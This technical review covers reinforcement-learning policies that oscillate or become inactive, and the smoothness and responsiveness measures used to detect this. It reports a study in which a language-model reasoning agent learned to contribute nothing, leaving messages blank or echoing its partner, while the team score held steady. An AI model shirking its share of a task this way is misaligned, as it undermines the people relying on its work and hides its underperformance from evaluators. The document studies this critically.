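Some tasks reward full power in one direction followed by full power in the other, which engineers call *bang-bang control*. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) use optimal control theory to explain when this is best. They take a system whose motion depends linearly on the action $a$. Let $\lambda$ be the future return the agent gains per unit of extra push at a given moment. The agent then chooses the $a$ between −1 and 1 that maximises $\lambda a$ minus the cost of the action.

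| Cost of the action | Best action | Best action as $\lambda$ goes from 0.1 to −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 if $\lambda$ is positive, −1 if it is negative | 1 → −1 |
| The size of the action, as with fuel | 1 above $\lambda = 1$, −1 below $\lambda = -1$, otherwise 0 | 0 → 0 |
| The square of the action, as with energy | $\lambda/2$, up to the limits | 0.05 → −0.05 |

The same small change in $\lambda$ can produce a complete reversal, no change or a slight adjustment, depending only on the reward's penalty for acting. If there is no penalty and $\lambda$ stays at exactly zero for a while, the rule doesn't determine the action. In continuous time, the best bang-bang controller may then have to switch infinitely often in a finite period, which is called *chattering*. A digital agent can switch at most once per step.

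A policy can take extreme actions without switching between them often. The fastest way to move a frictionless cart to a target and stop there is to accelerate fully for half the distance and brake fully for the other half, which takes only one switch. If the agent can still use only full power after it arrives, it starts to oscillate because every push overshoots.

Seyde and colleagues tested how much standard benchmarks depend on intermediate actions. In four algorithms, they replaced the usual policy, which can output any action in the range, with one that could choose only the minimum or maximum. Returns were about the same on most tasks. Ordinary policies trained with MPO, one of the four algorithms, had also drifted towards the extremes, especially on the Finger, Walker and Quadruped tasks. On a cart-pole task with an action cost, the policy used extreme actions to swing the pole up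 and actions near zero to keep it balanced, which is consistent with the table.

This casts some doubt on the assumption in Lee and colleagues' derivation that the best action lies inside the range. They say policies rarely reach the limits in practice. Seyde and colleagues found that policies often do, though with a different algorithm and on a version of Walker without an action cost. It would be worth checking whether a particular agent's actions reach the limits before applying the $M/\mu$ argument to it.

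Optimal control doesn't explain every near-binary policy. The clearest counterexample is the noiseless tracking task from the previous section, which Mysore and colleagues built in one dimension. The agent observes its signed distance from a goal, and its action moves it by exactly the chosen amount. The ideal rule is therefore linear, with each move equal to the observed distance. The agents instead learned a nearly binary rule, making a large move whose direction depended on the sign of the distance. If that move is 0.3, an agent that starts at a distance of 0.1 overshoots to −0.2, returns to 0.1 and repeats this forever.

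Mysore and colleagues show the result for TD3 and say the other algorithms behaved similarly, but they report no returns for this task. They suggest that the agents learn to oscillate early in training and then get stuck. A flat critic could produce the same behaviour. If the reward were minus the square of the remaining distance, the correct critic would have a curvature of −2 and a mixed derivative of 2, which gives the ideal slope of 1. A critic that learned the correct mixed derivative but only a tenth of the curvature would give a slope of 10. With actions limited to ±1, the agent would then push at full strength whenever the distance was above 0.1. Nobody has tested this explanation.

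### Noise, missing information and delay

A policy with a smooth rule may still flip because its input is noisy. In the gauge task from the first section, suppose a greedy agent has no memory and prefers to act whenever the latest reading is above 0.5. Before the rise, 16% of readings exceed 0.5 by chance, so the agent's preferred action differs between neighbouring steps about 27% of the time. Doubling the noise raises this rate to 43%.

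Memory would make the agent steadier but slower to respond. If the agent averaged the last four readings, only 2% of the averages before the rise would exceed 0.5. After the rise, old readings would hold the average down, and it would typically take three new readings to pass the threshold.

Delay can cause oscillation of its own, even with no noise and no error in the policy. In the tracking task, suppose that the goal jumps by 1 and then stays still, and that the agent applies the ideal linear rule to the distance from one step ago. The true distance then runs

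1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, …

and never settles, because the agent corrects errors that it has already corrected. Moving by only a quarter of the old distance gives 1, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.31, 0.19 and so on, with no overshoot. An agent that remembers its last action can do better still. It subtracts that action from the delayed reading, which gives the current distance, and then moves the full amount. Whether delay makes a policy oscillate therefore depends on what the policy can remember and whether it met the delay during training.

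### Policy churn

Churn also involves close values and unstable estimates, but the change occurs between successive versions of the policy. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, DeepMind researchers compared a network's preferred actions with those of a copy one update older, using stored experience from 15 Atari games. A single update changed the preferred action in about 9% of states for the DoubleDQN agent and 6% for R2D2. When the researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of states, the median guess was 1,000. At roughly 10% per update, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its preferred action about a million times in the average state.

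The researchers then looked for the cause by changing one part of the training at a time. Churn remained high when they fixed the data that the agent learned from or replaced its self-generated learning targets with actual returns. It dropped sharply when they froze most of the network and trained only a linear part. They propose that high churn requires both a non-linear network in which any update can affect every state and a noisy learning process.

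Churn may even be useful during training, because it makes the agent try different actions. Agents often learned well without any deliberate random exploration, but removing most of the churn as well often made performance collapse.

But someone watching an agent during training can mistake churn for oscillation. DoubleDQN updates its network every 16 frames, or about four times per second of game time, so a change of action may come from a new version of the policy rather than from oscillation within one version. Replaying the episode with frozen parameters separates the two. A near-tie between actions probably encourages both problems, but the study did not measure switching within episodes, so it doesn't show that agents with more churn also oscillate more. The study also distinguishes churn from what older theory calls "policy oscillation", in which training cycles endlessly through a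 set of policies.

### Which causes have researchers tested directly?

The strongest evidence for a cause comes from changing it and measuring the effect on actions. Researchers have done this for some proposed causes, but for others they changed the cause and measured only the return.

| Suspected cause | What researchers changed | Action smoothness | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation noise | Lee and colleagues made it ten times larger for trained TD3 policies on Walker | Sm rose from 2.01 to 2.39 | 4837 → 4688 |
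| Shape of the critic | Lee and colleagues added three penalties to the critic's training on Walker | Sm fell from 1.83 to 1.48 | 4589 → 5502 |
| No charge for large or changing actions | Seyde and colleagues added such charges on Quadruped | Smaller and smoother actions, with no score reported | Fell on the original reward |
| Short time steps | Tallec and colleagues shortened the steps for DDPG | Not measured | Fell on Ant and Half-Cheetah; varied more on Pendulum |
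| Sensor delay | Seyde and colleagues delayed the signals to trained policies | Not measured | Similar for ordinary and extreme-only policies |

(Lee and colleagues scale Sm differently from Mysore and colleagues, so the values are not comparable with those in the earlier CAPS table.)

The noise result is the easiest to interpret, because the policies stayed the same and only their input changed. On LunarLander, the same tenfold increase in noise raised Sm from 1.93 to 2.50 and lowered the return from 213 to 189. The time-step experiments support the claim that short steps make learning harder, but it is still an inference that short steps lead to more switching.

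The evidence on entropy bonuses is only suggestive. Mysore and colleagues found that SAC and PPO learned smoother policies than the other two algorithms without any special treatment, and suspected that random actions during training had helped the agents explore. In Lee and colleagues' runs, SAC was also much smoother than TD3 on Hopper (an Sm of 0.77 against 2.72) and had a higher return (3481 against 3056), but the two were about equally smooth on Ant and Reacher. SAC and TD3 also differ in other ways, so isolating the effect of the entropy bonus would require changing its weight within one algorithm.

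The experiments show that reshaping the critic can make the policy smoother, but they give less support to the specific claim about $M/\mu$. A training method called PAVE combines three penalties, two that aim to reduce the mixed derivative and one that preserves the curvature. In theory, reducing $M$ could backfire if the curvature disappears too. This apparently happened in one set of runs on Walker, where the first two penalties raised Sm from 1.83 to 2.10 and adding the third brought it down to 1.48. But in the main set of runs, on different hardware, the same two penalties lowered Sm from 1.99 to 1.50, with the return falling from 4834 to 4648. Based on the first result, Lee and colleagues call the curvature penalty a prerequisite, although their second result is evidence against that.

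They also seem to overstate the critic's role when they call its shape the root cause of unsteady actions. When they trained TD3 on LunarLander with CAPS, which penalises the actor and leaves the critic's training objective unchanged, Sm fell from 1.81 to 0.70 and the return rose from 228 to 249. Yet the critic's largest mixed derivative increased from 990 to 1,218, and the share of states with the required curvature fell from 35% to 28%. The actor is a separate network that only approximates the critic's peak, so it can be steady even when the peak is not.

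## Why do some policies learn to do nothing?

A policy can also fail by never changing its action. This usually starts early in training, when the agent is still bad at the task and acting mostly goes wrong. The policy learns to stop acting, and the agent then gathers very little of the experience that could teach it to act again.

### How the trap closes

In a hypothetical example, a robot arm can either try to pick up a part or leave it. A successful grasp earns +1, dropping the part earns −1, and leaving it earns 0. Early in training, the arm succeeds in a fifth of its attempts, so an attempt earns −0.6 on average. Leaving the part is the better choice at this stage, so training correctly discourages attempts.

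Let $p$ be the probability of an attempt and $m$ the average reward for one. A single adjustable number $\theta$ determines $p$ through $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The expected reward is $J = pm$. Policy-gradient training, which moves $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected reward, changes it in proportion to

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = m\,p(1-p)$$

With a step size of 0.1 and one episode per update, $p$ falls from 0.5 to 0.01 in about 1,800 updates. The arm makes only about 90 attempts in that time.

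Now an engineer fits a better gripper, and attempts start to succeed 90% of the time. An attempt would earn +0.8 on average, but the policy has almost stopped making them:

| Probability of an attempt | $p(1-p)$ | Attempts per 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 1 |

At $p = 0.01$, the gradient factor is about 25 times smaller than at 0.5. The last two columns show the same obstacle. Leaving the part earns zero, so only attempts change $\theta$. Each attempt changes it by nearly the full step, but attempts are so rare that the average change per episode is tiny.

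This arm does recover, but it takes about 1,350 updates to return to $p = 0.5$, three-quarters as long as the decline took. Recovery takes longer after a longer bad period, so a late improvement may leave too little training time to recover.

The outlook is much worse if the arm can improve only by practising. Suppose there is no new gripper, and the success rate stays at 20% until the arm has made 500 attempts. Once attempts are rare, each one lowers the odds of another by about 6% on average. By the 500th, the arm would attempt a grasp about once in four trillion episodes, so in practice it never learns to grasp.

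Agents that rely on a critic can also get stuck doing nothing. If the critic estimates the value of an attempt at −0.6, lower than that of doing nothing, an agent that always takes the highest-valued action never tries again and so never corrects the estimate. This is one reason to make such agents take random actions during training.

### What makes the trap more likely

Larger penalties for errors raise the success rate an agent needs before acting is better than doing nothing. If the reward is 1 for a success, $-k$ for a failure and 0 for doing nothing, that rate is $k/(1+k)$, which is 50% when $k = 1$ and 91% when $k = 10$. Early in training, an agent's success rate is usually well below 91%.

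Sparse rewards have a similar effect when movement has a cost, because the agent incurs the cost at every step and seldom finds the reward. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example from tasks where an agent should reach a goal at the lowest possible cost. When the signal for reaching the goal was at its weakest setting, the agent became nearly stationary. This policy would look best if judged by cost alone, but it very rarely reached the goal.

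A third, worse action can make the trap harder to escape. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) analyses how policy-gradient training changes an action's *logit*, the number that softmax turns into a probability. The logit changes at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage, which is the action's reward minus the policy's current average reward.

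Suppose the arm can also make a reckless grab, which always fails. It now leaves the part 97.5% of the time, makes a careful attempt 0.5% of the time and grabs recklessly 2% of the time. Careful attempts earn 0.8 on average, so the policy's average reward is −0.016. Leaving the part earns 0. Because this is above average, the logit for leaving rises at a rate of 0.0156, while the logit for a careful attempt rises at only 0.0041. The policy therefore leaves the part even more often, although a careful attempt would earn more on average.

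Mei and Osband tested a problem with three actions, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from a policy that chose the best action 1% of the time and the worst 94% of the time, ordinary training took more than 7,000 iterations to escape the wrong choice. This would not have been obvious from the reward, because the policy first moves towards the second action, which earns 90% of the maximum.

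Researchers had described this kind of lock-in before:

- In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), one bad starting point kept training near an inferior policy for about 8 million iterations.
- *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) defines a "committal rate", which measures how quickly an action's probability approaches 1 if the agent happens to keep choosing it. An algorithm that commits too quickly to inferior actions can't be sure of finding the best one.
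- *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) points out that a policy can also end up in this position because the environment changes and its old best action stops being the best.

These analyses mostly concern very small problems, so they show that the mechanism exists but not how often it affects large agents. In a slightly more realistic example, Dereventsov, Starnes and Webster (*Examining Policy Entropy of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Personalization Tasks*, 2022) rewarded agents for labelling handwritten digits correctly. The policy-gradient agent didn't use the labels 2, 7 and 8 for most of its training, although it solved the task about as quickly as an agent that learned action values. An agent that never uses three of the ten labels can be right at most about 70% of the time, but its learning curve alone would not show which labels were missing.

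### Does a passive policy score high?

A completely passive policy earns exactly the do-nothing baseline. High return can therefore hide complete inactivity only if that baseline is already close to what a good policy earns. Otherwise the low return gives it away, provided that someone has measured the baseline. (The same check applies to the inert agents in Subaharan's experiment and to language models that abstain or stall, which later sections cover.)

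Power-grid researchers use the do-nothing baseline most systematically. In the *Learning to Run a Power Network* competitions, agents reroute electricity to keep lines from overloading. The first, in 2019, used a simulated grid with 14 substations. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2019) reports that an agent that never changed the grid was "already robust most of the time" and did much better than one that acted randomly. Lines were overloaded only 3% of the time.

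That 3% matters more than it may seem, because an overload that lasts too long can disconnect a line and start a blackout, and a blackout reduced the score for the whole scenario to zero. Marot and colleagues later rescaled the scores so that doing nothing earned 0 and a planner that knew the future earned 100:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{do-nothing}}{\text{planner} - \text{do-nothing}}$$

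On one test scenario, one of the leading agents scored −10.5, worse than doing nothing, while the winner scored 90.2. The winner also followed a rule to do nothing as long as every line in the grid was below 80% of its capacity.

Doing nothing is a much weaker strategy on the harder grid from the 2022 competition. In *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025), the do-nothing agent kept the grid running for a median of 229 steps and had a mean score of 0, compared with 1,263 steps and a score of 41.8 for the TopoAgentFix agent. An agent that performs worse than doing nothing can score as low as −100, so becoming passive could still raise the score of an agent that began by making harmful changes.

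These do-nothing agents are hand-written baselines, not policies that became passive through training. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes them as a simple check that a trained agent has learned what its designers intended. The competitions show how well doing nothing scores, but they aren't evidence that agents commonly learn to do nothing.

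### Agents that stay still to stay safe

Safe reinforcement learning often limits the costs an agent may incur for events such as collisions. Agents can meet a strict limit by not doing the task. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025), a simulated hand had to turn a pen to a target position, and dropping the pen counted as a failure with a cost of 1. When the researchers reduced the cost limit to 0.01, the agent learned nothing about the task and stopped moving. Failures and task performance both fell as the limit became stricter, so the problem was visible in the return.

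The same researchers also studied a grid world in which an agent must reach a goal without entering water. The agent had no "stay" action, so it avoided the water by moving back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the episode ended. Its average return was low. The agent oscillated but was effectively inactive, so counting action changes alone would make it look restless.

Similarly, a robot that must cross a crowd can stop because it calculates that every way forward is unsafe. Roboticists have called this the *freezing robot problem* since 2010. The name originally described planners that follow fixed rules, but according to *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments*, a 2026 survey, planners trained by reinforcement learning often freeze too.

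In recent experiments, some learned policies froze in crowds and others rarely did. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal, 2026) counted a robot as frozen in any time step when its speed was below a low threshold. The paper's trained policy was frozen in less than 1% of time steps, while a standard rule-based planner froze much more. In the densest crowd, with 21 pedestrians in a 3 × 3 metre area, the trained policy reached the goal without a collision in 86.4% of episodes, compared with 74.8% for the planner. Two older learned methods froze more as the crowd grew, but they also collided often and succeeded in only 9.8% and 12.0% of episodes.

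The paper also says that large collision penalties can encourage freezing, but its comparison gives little support for this, at least for the penalty it used. A policy trained with that penalty but without the rewards meant to prevent freezing still succeeded in 79.6% of the densest episodes.

A reward can also discourage waiting too strongly. In *TASC*, Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026) trained a service robot with the same penalty for running out of time as for hitting someone. The robot ran out of time in fewer than 0.5% of episodes, but its rate of collisions with pedestrians rose from 4.5% with five pedestrians to 17.4% with ten. Malmir and colleagues think the reward probably made waiting too unattractive.

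The clearest case of learned inactivity behind a good score appeared when they retrained the policy eight times. Six of the resulting policies stood still when the room had no pedestrians, though all eight navigated normally when it had at least one. The main tests could not reveal this because they used five, seven and ten pedestrians. The four policies that used the full method had mean success rates of 92.4%, 88.1% and 78.6% in those tests, although three of them stood still in empty rooms. During training, the number of pedestrians varied evenly from zero to ten, so only about one episode in eleven had an empty room. Standing still earned a poor return in those episodes, but the average over all episodes could still look good.

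### Lazy teammates

When several agents share one reward, a passive agent can get credit for work that others did. Suppose a team succeeds 70% of the time when one member does nothing and 72% when it helps. The member is usually rewarded either way, and it would need about 8,000 episodes of each behaviour to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

This is called the *lazy agent* problem. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found it in a pair of language-model agents that solve mathematics problems, where one agent plans and the other carries out the reasoning. They measured each agent's contribution by hiding its latest message from the model and recording how much the prediction of the next message changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but afterward the reasoning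 agent often left its message blank or repeated what the planner had written.

One agent became nearly passive during training, but the team's score on the MATH500 test barely changed, going from 75.0 to 74.4. Telling the agents not to give trivial responses raised the score to 75.6, and a redesigned training method raised it to 78.4. The last improvement may not come entirely from reducing laziness, because the new method also taught the reasoning agent to discard its earlier work and start again.

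The researchers blame the inactivity on a part of the training formula that divides each attempt's learning signal by its number of turns. If a two-turn solution and a four-turn solution are equally good, each turn in the shorter one gets twice the weight. This favours short conversations, which are more common when one agent contributes little.

They say the bias also favours short attempts when the answer is wrong, but the formula implies the opposite, because it gives a wrong two-turn attempt a stronger penalty per turn than a wrong four-turn one. The explanation therefore works best when short attempts are often correct. Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not eliminate it, so the division can't be the only cause.

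A more direct remedy is to give each agent its own reward. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025) used a language model to create such rewards for a simulated rescue task. In one episode, an agent received a negative reward when it did nothing useful while its teammate made significant progress.

### When waiting is the right decision

*Optimal stopping* theory deals with the choice between acting now and waiting for more information. An agent should wait as long as it expects to gain more from further evidence than it loses by delaying.

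In another invented example, an agent can act, decline, or wait for another reading at a penalty of 0.10. The reward for acting is 1 if it is right and -1 if it is wrong, and the reward for declining is 0. Each reading indicates whether to act and is correct 80% of the time. If the chance that acting is right is 0.5, acting immediately gives an average reward of 0. A favourable reading raises that chance to 0.8, so acting then gives an average reward of 0.60. An unfavourable reading lowers it to 0.2, so the agent should decline. Both readings are equally likely, so another reading adds 0.30 to the average reward, which is more than the 0.10 penalty.

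| Chance that acting is right | Value of deciding now | Value of another reading | Cost of waiting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 (decline) | 0.064 | 0.10 | Decline |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Wait |
| 0.8 | 0.60 (act) | 0.064 | 0.10 | Act |

The values of 0.064 take into account that the next reading may bring the chance back to 0.5, and the agent can then wait again.

As in the gauge task, an inactive policy differs from a good one only after evidence in favour of acting, when the good policy acts at once and the inactive one still does nothing. Changing the penalty for waiting could also separate them, because the good choice at 0.5 is to stop waiting if the penalty for a reading is above 0.30. But a policy with frozen parameters can respond to a new penalty only if it observes that penalty. Otherwise an evaluator would have to retrain it.

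In the 2019 power-grid competition, one scenario had no line overloads, some had overloads that went away without any action, and others required the agent to intervene. A policy that always did nothing would pass the first two kinds and fail the third, while one that reacted to everything could fail the first two.

A service robot has good reason to wait while people block its path and to move once the room empties. The six faulty policies instead moved among pedestrians and stood still in an empty room, where the case for moving was strongest.

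Timing can also affect whether a stop is justified. Malmir and colleagues added a rule that stopped their robot's forward motion when a collision seemed close. With ten pedestrians, stopping when the estimated time to a collision fell below 0.5 seconds raised the success rate from 78.8% to 79.8%. A 2-second threshold reduced it to 52.9%, and collisions rose to 30.9% because the simulated pedestrians walked into the stopped robot. Real people would probably walk around a stationary robot more often, so the best threshold in the simulator may be wrong for a real corridor.

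A policy's failure to respond to strong evidence shows that it is inactive, but not why. The policy may have learned that acting is bad, or it may be unable to recognise the evidence. One way to investigate may be to give the policy more information and retrain it, as Mani and colleagues did in a grid world. Their agent had assigned low values to every cell, including the safe ones. When they gave the agent its distance to the nearest water and retrained it, it learned to distinguish safe cells from dangerous ones and reached the goal.

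## Which measures reveal these patterns, and when do they mislead?

Researchers measure temporal incoherence by reducing a sequence of probabilities or actions to a single number. On most common measures, lower is better, and a policy whose output never changes gets the lowest possible value. Researchers who use such a measure alone can therefore rank an unresponsive policy above a useful one.

### The measures in use

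Let $p_t$ be the probability of acting at step $t$ of an episode with $T$ steps, and let $a_t$ be the action itself. Subaharan computes three measures from the probabilities:

- The *largest one-step change* is $\max_t |p_t - p_{t-1}|$. The paper calls it "jerk", but in physics jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and this is only the difference between two neighbouring values.
- The *number of crossings* is how often $p_t$ moves from one side of 0.5 to the other.
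- The *decision time* is the first step above a threshold, $t^* = \min\{t : p_t > 0.6\}$. Its variance over repeated episodes serves as a measure of how consistently the policy builds up to a decision.

Other measures use the actions. The action oscillation ratio, from Chen and colleagues, is the share of steps at which the action differs from the previous one:

$$\xi = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\mathbb{1}[a_t \neq a_{t-1}]$$

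Here $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The share of passive steps is a similar count, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathbb{1}[a_t = a_{\text{passive}}]$.

For continuous actions, such as torques, the usual measure is the smoothness score of Mysore and colleagues:

$$Sm = \frac{2}{n f_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_i f_i$$

A Fourier transform splits the action signal into $n$ waves. $M_i$ and $f_i$ are the amplitude and frequency of wave $i$, and $f_s$ is the number of actions per second. Engineers often look for a single peak at a high frequency instead. Mysore and colleagues rejected this approach because the signals from neural networks often had moderate amplitudes across many frequencies, with no clear peak.

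### Three short series

Take three invented policies and ten values of $p_t$ from each:

- **A** alternates between 0.45 and 0.55, starting with 0.45.
- **B** stays at 0.30.
- **C** runs 0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.40, 0.58, 0.72, 0.82, 0.88, 0.90.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest one-step change | 0.10 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Crossings of 0.5 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| First step above 0.6 | never | never | 7 |
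| Action oscillation ratio, greedy | 1.00 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Action oscillation ratio, sampled (expected) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Share of passive steps, greedy | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

If the evidence for acting grew steadily from step 3 onwards, C is the only policy that followed it, yet C has the largest jump of the three. B did not respond to the evidence but has a perfect score on both jumps and crossings. A and C have the same share of passive steps, although A switches at every step and C switches only once.

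Sampling changes the ranking. Even a constant probability produces switches when the agent samples, so the inert B looks restless and C switches least.

Part of the problem with C comes from measuring first differences. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, train policies with a penalty based on the second difference, $a_{t+1} - 2a_t + a_{t-1}$, which is zero for a steady climb. The largest second difference is 0.20 for A and only 0.05 for C, which is a more sensible order. B still scores zero, as it would on any measure of unevenness, because it is constant.

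### Blind spots in the probability measures

A policy whose probability of acting alternates between 0.49 and 0.51 has as many crossings as one that alternates between 0.05 and 0.95. Equal counts are appropriate for a greedy agent, because both policies produce the same actions. An agent that samples its actions, however, acts about half the time at every step under the first policy and nearly reverses its behaviour at each step under the second. Counting only moves from below 0.4 to above 0.6, or back, excludes the small crossings, so A has none and C still has one. Some large swings are also left out of the count, with either rule. A policy that moves from 0.05 to 0.45 becomes nine times as likely to act but never crosses 0.5.

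The largest one-step change in confidence does not distinguish a policy that jumps by 0.8 once from one that does so fifty times. It also depends on the decision rate. If confidence climbs evenly from 0.1 to 0.9 over one second, the largest change is 0.08 at ten decisions a second and 0.008 at a hundred. The optimal policy for the gauge task in the first section scores 1, the worst possible value, because it waits and then commits completely.

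Timing variance is more misleading than either. If a policy never reaches the threshold, $t^*$ and its variance are undefined. Subaharan's results table prints 0.0 for such policies, which makes inactivity look like perfect consistency. The variance is also unreliable if a policy reaches the threshold only sometimes, since two early decisions in forty episodes can have a tiny variance. Evaluators should therefore also report the share of episodes that reached the threshold.

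Low variance in decision time may be a bad sign, even when every episode reaches a decision. If the evidence appears at step 20, 40 or 60 with equal probability, a policy that always responds three steps later decides at step 23, 43 or 63, a variance of 267. A policy that ignores the evidence and always decides at step 50 has a variance of 0. Measuring the delay from when the evidence appears swaps the two variances. The responsive policy's delay is always 3 steps, while the other policy's delays are 30, 10 and −10 steps, with a variance of 267. This correction requires knowing when the evidence appeared, and evaluators usually know that in a simulator but often don't elsewhere.

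### Blind spots in the action measures

The action oscillation ratio suits agents with a small set of discrete actions. When actions are continuous, consecutive actions are almost never exactly equal, so the ratio is close to 1 for nearly every policy.

The ratio also counts necessary and unnecessary switches alike. In one of Chen and colleagues' simulated driving tasks, the basic policy selected a lane change to the right at step 12, which they judged an improper oscillation, and one to the left at step 24, which they judged necessary. Their method suppressed the first change and allowed the second. Suppressing both would have lowered the ratio further but made the driving worse.

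$Sm$ combines the size and frequency of movements, so very different signals can have the same score. A single wave scores $2Mf/(n f_s)$. With $n = 100$, flipping between full power in opposite directions at every step scores 0.01. A tremor a tenth as strong at the same frequency scores 0.001, but so does a full-power swing that repeats every twenty steps. A score of 0.001 can therefore come from a tremor that may wear out a motor or a slow swing that may make a robot sway.

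The score is proportional to amplitude, so a policy can also lower it by halving every action while flipping just as often. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* guards against this by recording action size alongside return and smoothness for each training seed.

Mysore and colleagues warn that comparing $Sm$ between different problems is "not necessarily meaningful". Comparing it between papers can also mislead, even for the same problem. They report an $Sm$ of 0.00814 for SAC on LunarLander, with a return of 277.62. Kwak and Hwang give the same formula but report 0.296 for the same algorithm and task, with a return of 280.1. The returns differ by only 1%, but the smoothness scores differ by a factor of 36. The formula doesn't specify how to scale the amplitudes, how long a signal to use or how to combine several motors, and any of these choices might explain part of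 the gap. In *Image-Based Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness in Autonomous Miniature Car Racing* (2022), the same formula gives 93.47 for a car's steering without smoothing and 20.39 with it. (That study judged the driving by lap time and completion rate rather than return.) The drop within the study is informative, but the much larger gap between these scores and the LunarLander scores doesn't show how much more roughly the car steered.

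$Sm$ can also detect differences that a plot of the actions would not show. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) found $Sm$ more sensitive than a time-domain measure to small high-frequency components. This sensitivity is useful if those components heat a motor, but misleading if the machine filters them out.

The high-frequency energy share that Jiang and colleagues used for their humanoid avoids part of the scaling problem. They first subtract the average action, because otherwise a large constant torque would make the share low however much the robot trembled around it. The share has the opposite weakness to $Sm$, because a robot that stands almost still with a faint tremor can have a share near 1. Jiang and colleagues also report the average squared change from step to step, which would be tiny for such a robot, so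 the two numbers together are harder to misread.

### Changing the evidence and holding the rest fixed

A responsiveness test measures whether a policy responds to relevant evidence, which none of these measures can do. The evaluator gives the policy two inputs that differ only in the evidence and compares how likely it is to act in each case.

Two such tests use the gauge task, where readings hover around 0.4 before the rise and 0.6 after it. In both, the evaluator feeds in six readings without carrying out any action. In the first test, only the last reading varies, and the five before it are all 0.50, which is no evidence for or against a rise. In the second, the first five readings vary and the last is always 0.50.

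| Policy | Last reading changes from 0.40 to 0.60 | Five earlier readings change from 0.40 to 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal threshold rule | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 |
| Oscillating policy without memory | 0.12 → 0.88 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| Inactive policy | 0.04 → 0.05 | 0.05 → 0.05 |

The optimal rule doesn't react to a single reading of 0.60 because that reading raises the probability of a rise only to 0.49, and the rule waits for 0.95. An evaluator who ran only this test would wrongly conclude that the best policy was unresponsive and the oscillating one was excellent. A responsiveness test needs evidence strong enough that a good policy would change its decision. Increasing the evidence in stages and recording where the decision changes is even better.

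A matching control changes something irrelevant, such as the shade of a background pixel, to check that the probabilities stay the same. The altered inputs also need to be ones the policy could plausibly encounter. If a robot's camera shows an empty room while its distance sensor still reports a person, the robot's reaction is weak evidence of how it behaves in real empty rooms.

### What Galozy proves

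Galozy (2026), in *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*, gives a formal version of the test in the right-hand column. A policy shows *behavioural dependency* if its action probabilities depend on what it has stored in memory when the current observation stays the same. To measure this, the evaluator chooses two *probes*, which are short interactions that leave different information in memory, and then shows the policy the same observation $o^*$ after each. Let $R_\pi(p, o^*)$ be the policy's average action probabilities at $o^*$ after probe $p$. The *behavioural distance* is

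$$d(\pi) = \big\| R_\pi(p_0, o^*) - R_\pi(p_1, o^*) \big\|_1$$

which adds up the absolute differences over all actions. It runs from 0 to 2. With two actions, it is twice the difference in the probability of acting, so in the table above it is 2 for the threshold rule and 0 for the other two policies.

The most useful result links this distance to return. Suppose that the environment is in one of two hidden modes, which call for different actions at $o^*$, and that choosing the wrong action costs at least $\Delta$. If $d(\pi) \le \varepsilon$, then for some mix of the two modes the expected return is at most

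$$V_{\max} - \frac{\Delta}{2}(1 - \varepsilon)$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the highest return possible. The proof is short. If memory barely affects the policy, the probability of any action is nearly the same in both modes. The probabilities of the two correct actions can't add up to more than 1 within a single mode, so across the two modes they can't add up to much more than 1 either. At least one of them must then be close to a half or lower, and an environment that is always in that mode exposes the weakness. With $d = 0$, the policy loses at least $\Delta/2$ in its worse mode.

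The bound is looser than it needs to be. If the absolute differences add up to $\varepsilon$, no single action's probability can differ by more than $\varepsilon/2$, because the other actions' probabilities must offset any change in one. With this limit, the same proof gives $(1-\varepsilon/2)$ in place of $(1-\varepsilon)$. At $d = 1$, Galozy's bound allows a perfect worst-case return, while the tighter bound still implies a loss of $\Delta/4$.

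A small distance guarantees a weakness, but a large one doesn't guarantee competence, since a policy that reliably takes the wrong action in each mode also has $d = 2$. Even $d = 0$ isn't a fault if the current observation reveals everything relevant, because the policy then doesn't need memory. The distance also depends on the chosen probes and observation, and Galozy leaves open how to design good probes for complex environments.

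Two further results concern what happens to the distance when engineers alter a policy. Averaging two policies' action probabilities gives a distance no greater than the average of their distances, and it can give zero: if one policy goes left after probe 0 and right after probe 1, and another does the reverse, an equal blend is indifferent after both. Galozy also proves that further training on reward can shrink the distance, but only under a condition. Let $\delta$ be the share of training episodes in the rarer mode. If improving in the common mode pushes the distance down at a rate of at least $k$, and the rare mode's gradient has length at most $L$, then a small training step reduces the distance whenever

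$$\delta < \frac{k}{k+L}$$

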